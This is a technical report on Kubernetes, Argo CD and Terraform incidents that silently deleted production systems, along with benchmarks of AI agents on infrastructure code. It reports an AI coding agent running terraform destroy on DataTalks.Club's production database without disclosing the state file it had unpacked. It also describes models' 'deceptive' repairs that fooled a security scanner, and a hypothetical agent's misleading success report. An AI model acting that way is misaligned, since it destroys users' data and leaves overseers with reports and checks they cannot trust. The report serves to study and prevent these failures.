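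Reviewers at InfluxData read both the templates and the YAML generated from them. One YAML file held the old definition with the new one below it, so the change looked like an addition. Automated tests meant to catch such mistakes were misconfigured and did not run on that part of the repository.

Argo CD applied the objects in the file from top to bottom. The second definition overwrote the first, so the existing Application now pointed to the files for the IOx service. Argo CD removed the old services and installed the new one.

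### Reconnecting the data

The merge took place at 10:22 UTC, and InfluxData's monitoring reported failures three minutes later. By the time the company began its incident response at 10:37, customers had complained and all reads and writes were failing.

The engineers first thought of reverting the pull request, but they stopped almost immediately because Argo CD would have created a new InfluxDB Cloud without the customers' data or the records of their users and dashboards. Most of the data was still on disks that Kubernetes was configured to retain, but the objects connecting those disks to the database were gone. The engineers had to recreate these objects by hand before Argo CD could safely run again.

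InfluxData describes the recovery in this order:

1. The team restored etcd, a small database that held the service's metadata.
2. It restored ZooKeeper, which keeps the metadata for Kafka. ZooKeeper's volumes had not survived, so the team used an hourly backup.
3. It recreated Kafka's Pods one at a time. Kafka does not report itself ready until the cluster has a leader, so the team turned off the health checks that would have blocked the next Pod.
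4. It reopened the service for writes, which collected in Kafka until the storage engine could process them. Clients had been saving up data during the outage, so the team first added replicas and memory to handle the rush.
5. It recreated the storage Pods, which downloaded copies of the measurements from object storage, indexed them and then read the waiting writes from Kafka.
6. It turned Argo CD back on to create the remaining objects, then restored queries and scheduled tasks.

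InfluxData lost no data stored before the incident. Writes sent during the outage failed, but clients that kept retrying, such as the company's collection agent Telegraf, delivered theirs afterwards.

The company says the outage lasted just under six hours, with full service back at 16:04. Its status messages from the day suggest recovery took longer. At 17:23 the company still expected reads to return "within hours", and it announced their return at 18:14, nearly eight hours after the merge.

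### How a deletion travels through Argo CD

Argo CD can delete an Application's objects when they disappear from the Application's files (pruning) or when someone deletes the Application itself.

Argo CD does not prune during automatic syncs by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. Even with `prune: true`, it does not prune if the Application would have no objects left, unless the team has set `allowEmpty: true`. This check could not have helped InfluxData, because the overwritten Application still had objects, though they belonged to another service.

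When Argo CD prunes an object that owns others, it uses *foreground* deletion by default. The owner stays in the cluster, marked for deletion, while Kubernetes deletes the dependents. Before removing the owner, Kubernetes waits only for dependents whose owner reference has `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true.

Deleting an Application is different. The command `argocd app delete` removes the Application and everything it manages unless the user adds `--cascade=false`, as Argo CD's *App Deletion* explains. With `kubectl delete app`, the outcome depends on whether the Application carries this finalizer:

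```yaml
metadata:
  finalizers:
  - resources-finalizer.argocd.argoproj.io
```

If the Application has the finalizer, Argo CD deletes the managed objects before Kubernetes removes the Application. Otherwise, Kubernetes removes only the Application, and its services keep running.

In an app of apps, the two ways can combine. Suppose an engineer removes the file that defines a child Application. If the parent has pruning on, Argo CD deletes the child, and if the child has the finalizer, Argo CD also deletes every object the child manages. The text diff shows only the removed Application, perhaps 15 lines long, and none of the databases or services under it.

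Some teams generate Applications with an *ApplicationSet*, a template that can produce one for each cluster. Argo CD makes the ApplicationSet the owner of these Applications and gives each one the finalizer unless `preserveResourcesOnDeletion` is true. So deleting the ApplicationSet normally deletes all the Applications and the services they deployed.

The finalizer can also override what a user appears to have chosen. A Red Hat feature request describes a customer who deleted a child Application from Argo CD's tree view with the non-cascading option and expected its services to survive. The finalizer was still on the Application, so Argo CD deleted the services.

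A team can protect single objects with an annotation, or set the same options for a whole Application:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Prune=false` | Keeps the object when it disappears from the files; the Application may then show as out of sync |
| `Prune=confirm` | Waits for a person before pruning the object |
| `Delete=false` | Keeps the object when someone deletes the Application |
| `Delete=confirm` | Waits for a person before deleting the object along with the Application |

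Argo CD recommends the `confirm` options for objects such as *namespaces*, which are named sections of a cluster that contain other objects. The sync stays unfinished while Argo CD waits for confirmation to prune. A database needs both a `Prune` option and a `Delete` option, because the first applies only to pruning and the second only to the deletion of an Application.

### What InfluxData changed

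InfluxData added the `Prune=false` annotation to all its stateful objects. It chose the pruning option rather than the deletion one, which suggests that Argo CD had pruned the old services after the Application's source changed. It also annotated namespaces, because Argo CD might otherwise keep a StatefulSet but delete the namespace that contains it. A repeat of the mistake could still take the stateless services offline, but the team would not have to reconnect the databases.

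InfluxData now also stores each generated object in its own file, which makes the mistake easier to see in review because a second definition with the same name appears as an edit to an existing file. Its tools warn about duplicates before a change goes to review. They have to ignore the version part of `apiVersion`, since `networking.k8s.io/v1beta1` and `networking.k8s.io/v1` can refer to the same object.

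The company also turned on `FailOnSharedResource=true`, which makes Argo CD stop a sync if another Application already manages one of the objects. This guards against related mistakes, such as an Application that points to the wrong namespace. It might not have prevented the 2021 deletion, because both definitions were in one file and probably belonged to the same parent.

In its first report, InfluxData also planned to have reviewers read the diff from an Argo CD dry run. For this pull request, a dry run of the parent Application would have shown that an existing Application's source was changing. A reviewer could have stopped the merge because of that change, but to see which services would be deleted, they would also have had to compare the cluster with the child Application's new files.

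These changes concern deletions by Argo CD. InfluxData had another outage in May 2025, which the company's *Cloud2 and Serverless Query and Write API Availability Issues AWS EU-Central-1* (2025) traces to a deployment in which staff had to delete and recreate an immutable Kubernetes object by hand. The procedure had worked in staging. Two minutes after staff began the manual step, an alert reported that some services in several production clusters could no longer authenticate with each other.

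### Missing files and a moved namespace

In two other incidents, the files themselves disappeared. Ory, which makes login software, lost three files that kept its applications synchronised across clusters. Someone from the company explained in its public chat that an automated job had removed them by mistake. With the files gone, the controller deleted all the Pods.

In the other case, an AI coding agent deleted the root configuration of a repository managed by Flux, and the company lost its production system. *How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, reports recovering it in 11 minutes with three commands and credits GitOps for the speed. InfluxData also used GitOps, but putting its files back would have produced an empty database.

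While reorganising a *chart*, a package of Kubernetes descriptions, Datadog engineers moved a namespace out of it. The company's newer deployment system deletes objects from the cluster when they are removed from a chart, so the next deployment requested the namespace's deletion. Its contents did not disappear until four days later.

Bernaille's *How the OOM Killer Deleted My Namespace, and Other Kubernetes Tales* explains the delay. Before Kubernetes empties a namespace, it requests a list of every kind of object the cluster supports. The part of the API that supplied performance measurements was not responding, so the list was incomplete and Kubernetes did not delete the namespace's contents. It deleted them once the list was complete.

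Anyone looking for the cause on the fourth day would naturally have started with recent changes. Since version 1.14, Kubernetes has deleted as much as it can without waiting for the full list, and since 1.16 it has recorded the errors on the namespace. Because deletion now starts sooner, there is less time to notice the mistake, but the cause is easier to find.

### Namespaces with an invalid owner

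Namespaces can also disappear without any edit. One team wrote an operator that installed several software projects and created namespaces for them. Some of those namespaces occasionally vanished, although no user had deleted anything and the operator's code contained no delete requests.

The team turned up the logging on the API server and waited for it to happen again. The log showed that the request came from the *garbage collector*, the part of Kubernetes that deletes objects whose owner is gone.

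The operator had set its own custom resource as the owner of each namespace, so that uninstalling would clean everything up. But the custom resource was inside a namespace, and Kubernetes does not allow such an object to own a cluster-wide object such as a namespace. The API server accepted the owner reference anyway. When the program that contains the garbage collector restarted, as it occasionally did on the team's overloaded test machine, the collector could not find a valid owner and deleted the namespace and its contents.

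The rule was not in the documentation until February 2019, after the team's mistake was already in the code. In a similar case, reported in a Kubernetes bug thread from May 2020, a user had copied objects from one namespace to another and kept their owner references. According to Kubernetes' current documentation on owners and dependents, since version 1.20 the collector issues a warning instead of deleting a cluster-wide object for this reason.

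### Deleting a resource definition

Deleting a custom resource definition also deletes every object of the kind it defines, in all namespaces. Kubernetes deletes the objects before it removes the definition, because the API server could no longer store or return them without the definition.

The operator handles each of these deletions as it would a single one. With the default settings of Zalando's operator, deleting the `postgresql` definition would delete every database that the operator manages, along with their persistent volume claims. The diff would show one removed definition, and the files for the databases might be unchanged in other repositories.

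If the custom resources have finalizers, Kubernetes cannot finish deleting their definition until the operator has cleaned up. If the same change also removed the operator, nothing is left to do the clean-up, and the objects stay stuck in deletion. An administrator can remove the finalizers by hand, since they are only a list of keys on the object (Kubernetes, 2021). This skips the clean-up, so a cloud database that the operator would have deleted may keep running with no Kubernetes object to represent it.

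A user can also add a finalizer that no controller handles. The stored object then stays in the cluster until someone removes the finalizer. This is poor protection for a database, because the operator still receives the deletion request and may start deleting the data.

Finalizers can fail across many clusters at once. In *How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters*, Ding describes a night when several clusters could no longer create or delete Pods. Their finalizers and readiness checks all depended on one old inventory service, and a number in its database had grown too large for the integer type its code used to read it. The developers had a fix, but deploying it required new Pods, which the clusters could not create, so engineers had to install it manually.

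### A production operator connected to staging

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs about 8,000 websites and applications on Kubernetes with a small team. *When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline*, by two of its engineers (Barros and Henschel, 2023), describes an edit that disabled one version of Drupal, a program for managing websites. When the edit was deployed, a bug introduced into the deployment tool shortly before made one of the cluster's components connect to CERN's staging environment.

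One of CERN's operators connects the websites to CERN's central login system and manages their life cycle. It can delete the projects that contain the sites' Kubernetes objects. If the staging service had no record of the production sites, the operator may have treated them as discontinued. CERN had prepared for the service failing to respond, but not for the operator using the wrong address and reaching a different, working service.

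The change reached production at 14:44, and the first alerts came six minutes later. At 15:23 the team restored the previous configuration without knowing what had happened, and two minutes later it switched off the operators. It did not understand the extent of the damage until 16:40. CERN's main website, home.cern, returned at 21:00, and the team had recovered all the cluster's resources by 16:00 the next day.

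Reverting the configuration did not bring the websites back. The team had to restore the Kubernetes objects from backups, reattach the storage volumes, and ask colleagues for help with databases outside the cluster. CERN runs its clusters separately, which kept the deletions from spreading.

CERN tests changes automatically, reviews the code and checks each release by hand in staging. A staging check could easily miss this fault, because components there are supposed to connect to staging.

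### A selector that matched every service

Ding's other deletion case started with one load balancer. The cluster had about 2,000 machines and 30,000 Pods, and a custom operator managed its load balancers through objects named `AppLoadBalancer`. Each load balancer sent traffic to Kubernetes Services, which give groups of Pods a stable network address. The operator marked the Services with the load balancer's name so that it could find them later.

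At 17:00, a test engineer accidentally created an `AppLoadBalancer` with a name longer than 63 characters, and then deleted it. The operator started its clean-up:

1. It built a search for Services marked with the load balancer's name.
2. The standard Kubernetes library that it used allows at most 63 characters there, so it returned an empty search. The cluster had accepted the name because the company's modified version of the library allowed 127.
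3. An empty search matches everything, as a comment in the library's code states.
4. The operator deleted every Service in the cluster.

At 17:30, the audit log showed that all the deletion requests had come from one address, which belonged to the operator. Nobody had changed its code for 90 days. The engineers shut it down 15 minutes later.

At 18:10 a second problem appeared, when the cluster could not create new Pods. Before creating a Pod, it consulted several *webhooks*, external programs that check or modify objects, and it reached them through Services that no longer existed. The engineers restored those Services at 19:20. For the other Services, they collected descriptions from audit logs and monitoring data and asked the owners to recreate them, which led to further mistakes. The last Service was back at 22:25.

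### Edit, diff and documented behaviour

In these incidents, an edit to the desired state, a visible deletion and documented behaviour did not always go together:

| Incident | Did someone edit the desired state? | Did the text diff show a deletion? | Did the controller follow its documentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfluxDB Cloud, 2021 | Yes, to add an Application | No, it appeared to show only additions | Yes, if pruning was on |
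| Ory | Yes, an automated job did | Yes, three removed files | Yes, as far as Ory's explanation goes |
| blendedlabs | Yes, an AI agent did | Yes, the root configuration | Probably, if pruning was on |
| Datadog | Yes, to reorganise a chart | Yes, though it looked like a move | Yes |
| Namespaces with an invalid owner | No, a restart set off the deletion | There was no diff | Yes, but the rule was undocumented at first |
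| CERN | Yes, to disable a Drupal version | No | It followed its rules with data from the wrong service |
| Load balancer | Yes, one object created and deleted | There was no pull request | No, the operator had a bug |

In the table, a removed file counts as a visible deletion even if nobody reviewed it. Requiring a person to approve any removal of a root file could have stopped the change in the Ory and blendedlabs incidents, but it would not have helped CERN.

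### Delayed deletion and limits

Delayed deletion had already saved some of CERN's data. Its storage system detached a project's volumes when the project disappeared and recorded a later time to delete them. After the incident, the engineers removed that time and the reference to the old claim, which let them reattach the volumes.

Barros and Henschel recommend the same approach elsewhere. A controller can first stop serving a website, switch off a server or detach a volume, and delete the contents only after a grace period of one week to three months. If the deletion was a mistake, people notice the outage while the data still exists. The websites still go offline, and the team pays for unused storage in the meantime. The approach is also harder to apply to resources outside the cluster, and Barros and Henschel leave open how to back those up before a deletion.

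Ding recommends limiting the rate at which operators delete or modify objects, and sending an alert when a cluster behaves abnormally. If the load-balancer operator had been limited to deleting one Service a minute, it could have removed at most 45 before the engineers shut it down. A fixed maximum would be stricter. For example, an operator that usually deletes two or three Services a day could stop after ten until someone approves more, but every legitimate large clean-up would then need approval too.

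Both kinds of limit work better if staff know how to stop the controller. In Argo CD, setting `enabled: false` under `syncPolicy.automated` turns off automatic syncs for an Application, even if pruning is on. This edit has no effect on an Application generated by an ApplicationSet, according to Argo CD, so the team needs a different procedure for those. The team should try that procedure in advance, because Argo CD checks for changes every two to three minutes by default.

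A limit on deletions also has to count the objects that each request deletes indirectly. Deleting a namespace, a resource definition or an Application takes one request, so an operator limited to ten deletions could still remove a whole production system with the first. Before deleting such an object, the controller would have to count everything that would be deleted with it, or always require confirmation, as Argo CD does for a namespace with `Prune=confirm`.

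## An AI agent, a replaced state file and the DataTalks.Club database

Terraform can also delete a whole production system with one command. On 26 February 2026, the AI coding agent Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` and deleted the servers, network and database of DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

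The command that deleted the database reached production because a different state file had replaced the one in the working folder. No edit to a configuration file caused the deletion. DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the evening step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He added some details in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

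### A plan to create what already existed

Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Terraform already managed the course platform there, and he added the new site to the same configuration so that both could share a private network. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he chose to combine them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev was working on a new computer. The state file was on the disk of his old one, but he assumed it was in S3, AWS's file storage. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the course platform and planned to create the platform again. The plan listed about a hundred resources, but Grigorev had expected five or six.

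Grigorev noticed the long list, which was a sign of the problem. But the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it began applying the plan while he was still thinking about the list's length. By the time he stopped it, AWS had created some duplicates alongside the production system.

### The archive and the destroy command

The clean-up then went as follows:

1. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
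2. Meanwhile he packed the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, into an archive and copied it to the new one. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old.
3. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. The old state file, which listed the course platform, replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent had trouble deleting some duplicates individually. It proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.
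5. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. It deleted the database, the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers and the machine through which he reached the other servers.

The agent's reasoning in the fourth step would have been sound before the archive arrived. By default, `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists, so its effect depended on which file was in the folder:

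| State file in the working folder | What it listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on the new computer at first | Nothing | Nothing |
| The file from the interrupted apply | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The file from the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

The word "destroy" is explicit, and Grigorev knew that the command would delete things, but he was wrong about which ones. A text diff could not have revealed his mistake, because teams normally keep state files out of Git (they can contain passwords) and replacing the state file required no change to the configuration.

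`terraform state list` would have printed the name of every object in the state file, and `terraform plan -destroy` would have printed everything that a destroy command would delete. Normally `terraform destroy` prints that list too and waits for a person to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which does not wait.

A saved plan would have given further protection, because Terraform does not apply a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. A deletion plan saved before the agent unpacked the archive would therefore have failed afterwards. None of this applies to the deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, where an agent called an API directly and no state file determined what was deleted.

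Grigorev does not blame the agent, since he saw the command and did not stop it. He also says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy` if he had been working by hand. Grigorev knew what was in the archive, but when the agent proposed running `destroy`, it did not mention that it had unpacked the archive or what the archive contained.

### Getting the data back

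Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. Then he found no snapshots in the AWS console. The event log still listed the latest backup, but the link to it didn't work. RDS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. It does this by default, which Grigorev hadn't known.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and received an answer in 40 minutes. The support staff confirmed that AWS had received an API request to delete everything. They also found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account. AWS made it visible about 24 hours after the deletion, and he restored the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

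While he waited, he rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform fairly quickly, because the configuration described it. He could also create a new database from the configuration, but it was empty. If AWS had not kept a hidden copy of the original database, the submissions from older courses would have been permanently lost.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to S3. If it had been there at the time, it probably would not have gone missing or been replaced, because Terraform would have read the state from S3 and ignored a file unpacked into the folder. The destroy command would still have deleted both the development and production versions of the platform, because one state file then covered both.

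His other changes address that risk. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS, gave the new project its own Terraform setup, and now exports a nightly copy of the data that neither Terraform nor deleting the database can remove. An automated job also restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it. He now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting agents run them.

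He kept development and production in a single AWS account because he works alone and considers separate accounts too much overhead. He also doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He recalls a social-media post about an agent that could not run a file-deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but blocking `terraform destroy` would clearly not have stopped his agent from deleting the database with AWS's command-line tool, which it was already using. If the agent had held credentials only for a development account, neither Terraform nor the command-line tool would have reached production.

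### Spotify's deleted clusters

People have made the same mistakes without an AI agent. *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact* (Xia, 2019) describes two incidents at Spotify, which then had three production clusters on Google's managed Kubernetes service.

In the first, Xia, an infrastructure engineer, deleted a production cluster of 50 machines, apparently mistaking it for a test cluster. Restoring it took three and a quarter hours. The scripts for creating clusters had bugs, the documentation was incomplete, and the process had to restart from the beginning whenever it failed.

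To prevent a repeat, the team began to describe its clusters in Terraform. A month after the first deletion, this work caused the second incident. The team had set up review builds, which run automatically on each pull request, without knowing that they changed the shared Terraform state. It then merged two pull requests in the wrong order.

One possible sequence fits these facts, though Xia's slides do not explain the mechanism. A review build may have recorded a cluster in the shared state before the team merged the block that described it. If the team merged a different pull request first, Terraform would delete the cluster because it was in the state but not in the configuration, even if each text diff showed only added lines.

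The engineers merged the remaining pull request to recreate the cluster, but Terraform lacked the permissions it needed. They granted sufficient permissions, but these differed from the ones in the code. This changed Terraform's view of the clusters, which evidently led to another deletion. The incident lasted from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Listeners noticed little, because Spotify was still moving to Kubernetes and had told its teams to move only part of each service. Once engineers removed the deleted clusters from the company's own directory of running services, traffic went to the copies outside Kubernetes. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*, a training exercise based on the talk, adds that the configuration and deployment tools were stored outside the clusters, so the team could rebuild the clusters without losing anything irreplaceable. Other engineers had to, for example, start extra servers and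 replace network addresses they had written into their code.

Spotify then had its tools post Terraform's dry-run output as a comment on each pull request and required branches to be up to date before a merge. Later that year, Lamon and Macleod (2019) wrote in *To Infinite Scale and Beyond* that one reason not to depend on a single large cluster was that a Terraform mistake could delete all of it.

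Two smaller incidents resemble Xia's first deletion. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) reports that a script for deleting a test cluster removed components of the production cluster because the *context*, the setting that determines which cluster Kubernetes commands act on, pointed to the wrong one. Some users lost access to services, and the ministry resolved the incident in just over three hours. In *Kubernetes whoops*, Hicks (2024) describes running a Terraform delete command that he expected to affect only some rented test machines. It also deleted the Kubernetes cluster that hosted his websites.

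In these two incidents and in Xia's first deletion, someone meant to delete something but misunderstood what the command would affect. In Spotify's second incident, nobody meant to delete anything, but, as at DataTalks.Club, Terraform's state had changed without the engineers noticing. An agent can make the process faster. Grigorev's agent was applying the plan before he had finished thinking about the list, whereas a person typing the commands would have had to pause between them.

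### An agent that updates the configuration

Several research groups have tested AI agents on infrastructure code. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the problem of mismatched state. It concerns *drift*, the differences that appear when someone changes the real system without editing the configuration. For instance, an engineer may enlarge a server in the AWS console during an outage, and Terraform would shrink it again at the next apply.

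The researchers built an agent system, NSync, that edits the configuration to include such changes. It works from the cloud's *audit log*, which records API requests whether they came from Terraform, the console or a script. NSync filters out requests that changed nothing, infers what the engineer did, and writes an edit for the Terraform files. It is allowed to preview the result of the edit but not to apply it.

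For the test, the researchers deployed five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They changed the running systems in 372 ways, most of them taken from AWS's procedures for common tasks, and kept a correct configuration for each change. An edit passed only if a Terraform plan, run against the correct state, listed nothing except imports of objects that Terraform had not managed before.

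| Agent | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| General agent with file-editing tools and a command line | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The single-attempt figure is closer to what a team would get from an unattended agent, and at that rate one in five of NSync's edits still left Terraform with a wrong change to make. The study includes no count of how many of those edits would have led Terraform to destroy an object.

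The general agent relied on ordinary Terraform plans, which treat the outdated configuration as correct and propose changing the real system to match it. Sometimes the agent wrongly concluded from a correct plan that applying the configuration would fix the drift, which would have undone the engineer's work. NSync has a tool that reports only the resources that differ and where the code defines them. Removing that tool reduced NSync's success within three attempts from 98% to 60% on one project.

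*Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Updates with LLM Agents* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes TerraFault, a system that uses agents to search for bugs in the infrastructure tools themselves. The researchers argue that developers test these tools thoroughly for first deployments but much less well for later updates, where there are too many combinations of resources to try. Their prototype found bugs even in simple updates. An agent could therefore understand an edit correctly and still fail to predict what Terraform will do with it.

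### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Recent tests mostly measure whether a model can write good configuration. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) had seven models write AWS configurations for 17 scenarios. It checked whether each configuration was valid, whether Terraform could produce a plan from it, and whether it passed two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy.

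These abilities were largely separate. GPT-5.4 wrote valid code most often, in 85.3% of its attempts, but Terraform could plan only 73.1% of that valid code. When Claude Opus 4 was given detailed security instructions, 92.5% of its valid configurations passed Trivy but only 23.1% passed Checkov. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks model-generated configurations for security policy violations.

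When a test asks a model to write a new configuration, there is no state file or running system, so every plan consists of additions. A high score therefore does not show whether the model knows that turning on `storage_encrypted` for an existing database replaces it.

In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three older models existing Terraform files with a security fault and asked for a minimal repair. They compared the plans from before and after the repair, using made-up credentials and no real cloud account. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the scanner's warning in 83.3% of its 96 repairs.

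Some of these repairs left the fault in place. Human reviewers examined 14 of this model's repairs to real-world files for which plans could be compared, and judged ten deceptive. In nine of those, the model had rearranged a permission that covered every resource so that Checkov no longer recognised it, without narrowing the permission. The other two models produced nine and eight deceptive repairs out of 14. These shares are uncertain because the samples are small and nearly all the first model's cases concern one rule. The reviewers found no deceptive repairs among 31 others that needed extra scaffolding before Terraform could plan them.

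*SWE-InfraBench*, by Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, also tests edits to existing code, here for AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in a programming language. An edit counts as correct if it passes the tests supplied with the task. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares agent and human changes to AWS configurations in Terraform, using 2,645 matched pairs from real GitHub pull requests. It finds no detectable difference in how often agents and humans introduce practices that make infrastructure wasteful or hard to maintain. Its examples of poor practice include keeping Terraform's state on a local disk, as Grigorev unknowingly did.

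*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for side effects. It gave agents 12 tasks, such as restarting a failed storage system or correcting a scheduler's settings, and full control of the test machines. Automated checks then examined the machines. Some tested whether the original data was intact or whether the repair survived a restart.

Across 18 combinations of agent and model, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks for a working repair, 80.9% of those for durability and 38.9% of those for cleaning up. Another language model reviewed the 16,511 commands the agents ran and flagged 27 as dangerous, including some destructive shortcuts. That is a small share, but Grigorev lost his platform to one command. The tasks do not yet include managed cloud services, and the agents mostly operate machines directly instead of editing a desired state.

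| Study | Is there a running system before the edit? | Could the test reveal a destroyed object? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, on AWS | Yes, if the plan lists the deletion |
| Vargas and colleagues | No | No, there is nothing to destroy |
| Alsaid and colleagues | No | No, there is nothing to destroy |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, on test machines | Yes, after the fact, where a check covers it |

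None of these studies tests whether a model can predict, before an edit is applied, which running objects it will delete, restart or empty. Such a test may exist, but no published one turned up. It would not be hard to design. Researchers would give the model a configuration, its state file, the provider's version and a proposed edit, and ask it to list the effects. They would then apply the edit to a disposable copy and compare the results with the model's list.

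The RDS edits to encryption, version and server size would make good test cases. A model allowed to run `terraform plan` can see in the output that the encryption edit forces a replacement. The plan does not show the interruptions caused by the version and server size edits, so those two would be more revealing.

### "I changed one attribute"

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to encrypt the `education` database from the RDS example. The agent edits the file, applies the change and reports, "I changed one attribute, and the apply succeeded." Both statements are true, but the agent doesn't mention that Terraform also deleted the database and created an empty one.

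A quick look at the system would not necessarily reveal this. AWS lists a database named `education`, which is running and encrypted, as the engineer wanted. To learn what happened to the old one, someone has to compare evidence from before and after the change:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is this still the same database? | The permanent resource ID that RDS assigns, and the creation time |
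| Is the data still there? | Row counts for a few important tables |
| Has the change taken effect? | RDS's list of pending modifications |
| What did the tools ask AWS to do? | The delete, create and modify requests in the audit log |
| Can the team go back? | A snapshot that someone has restored successfully |

A database's name is poor evidence that it is the original, because Terraform gives the replacement the same name. The resource ID is better evidence, since a new database always gets a new ID. The same is true of Kubernetes objects. For example, a StatefulSet that Flux has deleted and recreated keeps its name but has a different UID, and its Pods have recent start times.

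The audit log could have shown which objects at DataTalks.Club were duplicates before the deletion. Grigorev's agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. The log would have contained a creation request for each object that the interrupted apply had made that evening. Anything in the state file without such a request belonged to production, including the database.

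Changes can be hard to find in the log. In one of the projects that Yang and colleagues used, each test produced 612 log entries on average, of which only eight or nine recorded a change. Entries can also arrive late or out of order, so a check made seconds after the apply may miss some. AWS's log of infrastructure changes doesn't cover what happens inside the database, so if an operator drops the `phone` column with an SQL statement, someone has to query the table to find out.

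An agent can collect all this evidence, but a person or a separate script should compare the actual values rather than rely on the agent's summary. After the deceptive repairs that Alsaid and colleagues found, an agent could have truthfully reported that the scanner's warning was gone, although the permission itself, and nothing else, showed that the fault remained.

Checking the plan or listing the state file's contents before the apply can prevent the loss, whereas row counts taken afterwards can only reveal that the data is gone. For the change of server size, a check straight after the apply would find the same database with all its data and no restart. A complete report would then say that AWS has accepted the new size but will not apply it until the maintenance window early on Monday, when the database will restart.

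## The cases compared: where the action was visible and what would have stopped it

Checking a system after an apply cannot bring back a deleted database, so it matters where someone could have seen the deletion beforehand. The table lists fourteen of the cases.

| What someone edited | What caused the action | Where it was visible beforehand | Could the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS encryption, turned on | The AWS provider marks the attribute as forcing replacement | Terraform plan | Only from a backup |
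| RDS version, 14 to 15 | RDS upgrades the existing database | Plan, as an update; the outage only in documentation | Only from a backup, without later writes |
| RDS server size | RDS restarts the database in its maintenance window | Plan, as an update; the restart only in documentation | Yes, with another restart |
| Nothing, or an unrelated line | A lookup returned a newer machine image | Plan | The server yes, data on its disk no |
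| One item removed from a `count` list | Terraform identifies the servers by position | Plan | The servers yes, data on their disks no |
| StatefulSet storage size, with Flux `force: true` | Kubernetes rejects the edit, and Flux replaces the object | Dry run, as an error; the replacement only in documentation | Usually, after an outage |
| CloudNativePG image, 16 to 18 | The operator stops all servers and converts the data | Only in documentation | Only from a backup, once the upgrade has succeeded |
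| Kafka timeout under Strimzi | The operator compared a number with a text | Nowhere | Yes, no data was at risk in the reported case |
| Column name under the Atlas operator | The operator compares only the two table structures | Generated SQL, if the team asks for it | Only from a backup |
| Zalando database, five servers to three | Retention and reclaim policies | Settings in the live cluster | Yes, if the remaining servers have all the data |
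| Zalando `postgresql` resource, removed | The operator deletes the storage claims by default | Text diff, as a removed resource; the lost storage only in documentation | Only from a backup |
| New Application at InfluxData | Its name matched an existing Application | Dry run, as a changed source; the deletions nowhere in it | Yes, in six to eight hours |
| Drupal version at CERN, disabled | A bug connected production to staging | Nowhere | Yes, by the next day |
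| No configuration file, at DataTalks.Club | An old state file replaced the current one | Plan for the destroy command | Yes, because AWS still had a hidden snapshot |

None of the text diffs showed what would happen to the data. A Terraform plan listed the full deletion in four cases: the encryption edit, the newer image, the shortened list and DataTalks.Club.

The encryption edit is the easiest to predict, because the provider's schema determines whether it forces replacement. Everyone who uses the same provider version gets the same replacement, so one engineer can learn the rule and warn the others.

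In the shortened-list, Zalando scale-down and DataTalks.Club cases, the outcome depended on information in the state file or the live cluster. Two teams can therefore merge identical edits and get different results, and a reviewer who sees only the repository cannot tell which to expect. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss at DataTalks.Club to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which did not appear in any pull request.

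The operator's code determined what the CloudNativePG and Kafka edits did, and that code differs between versions. CloudNativePG has performed major upgrades only since version 1.26, and Strimzi has checked brokers before removing them only since 0.38. An engineer therefore has to read the documentation for the installed version, though the documentation would not have revealed the faulty comparison in Strimzi.

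Defaults often determined how much data survived. By default, RDS deletes automated backups with the database, Zalando's operator deletes the persistent volume claims, and the Atlas operator applies drops without approval. A default isn't visible in a file that omits the setting. Teams can set the value explicitly, even when it matches the default, so that a later change to it appears in the text diff.

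### A rule on Terraform's machine-readable plan

People overlook deletions in long plans, but a script can search every plan for them. These commands save a plan and convert it to JSON, a text format that other programs can read:

```text
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan > plan.json
```

HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents the result. The `resource_changes` list has an entry for each object. For the encryption edit, an abridged entry would look like this:

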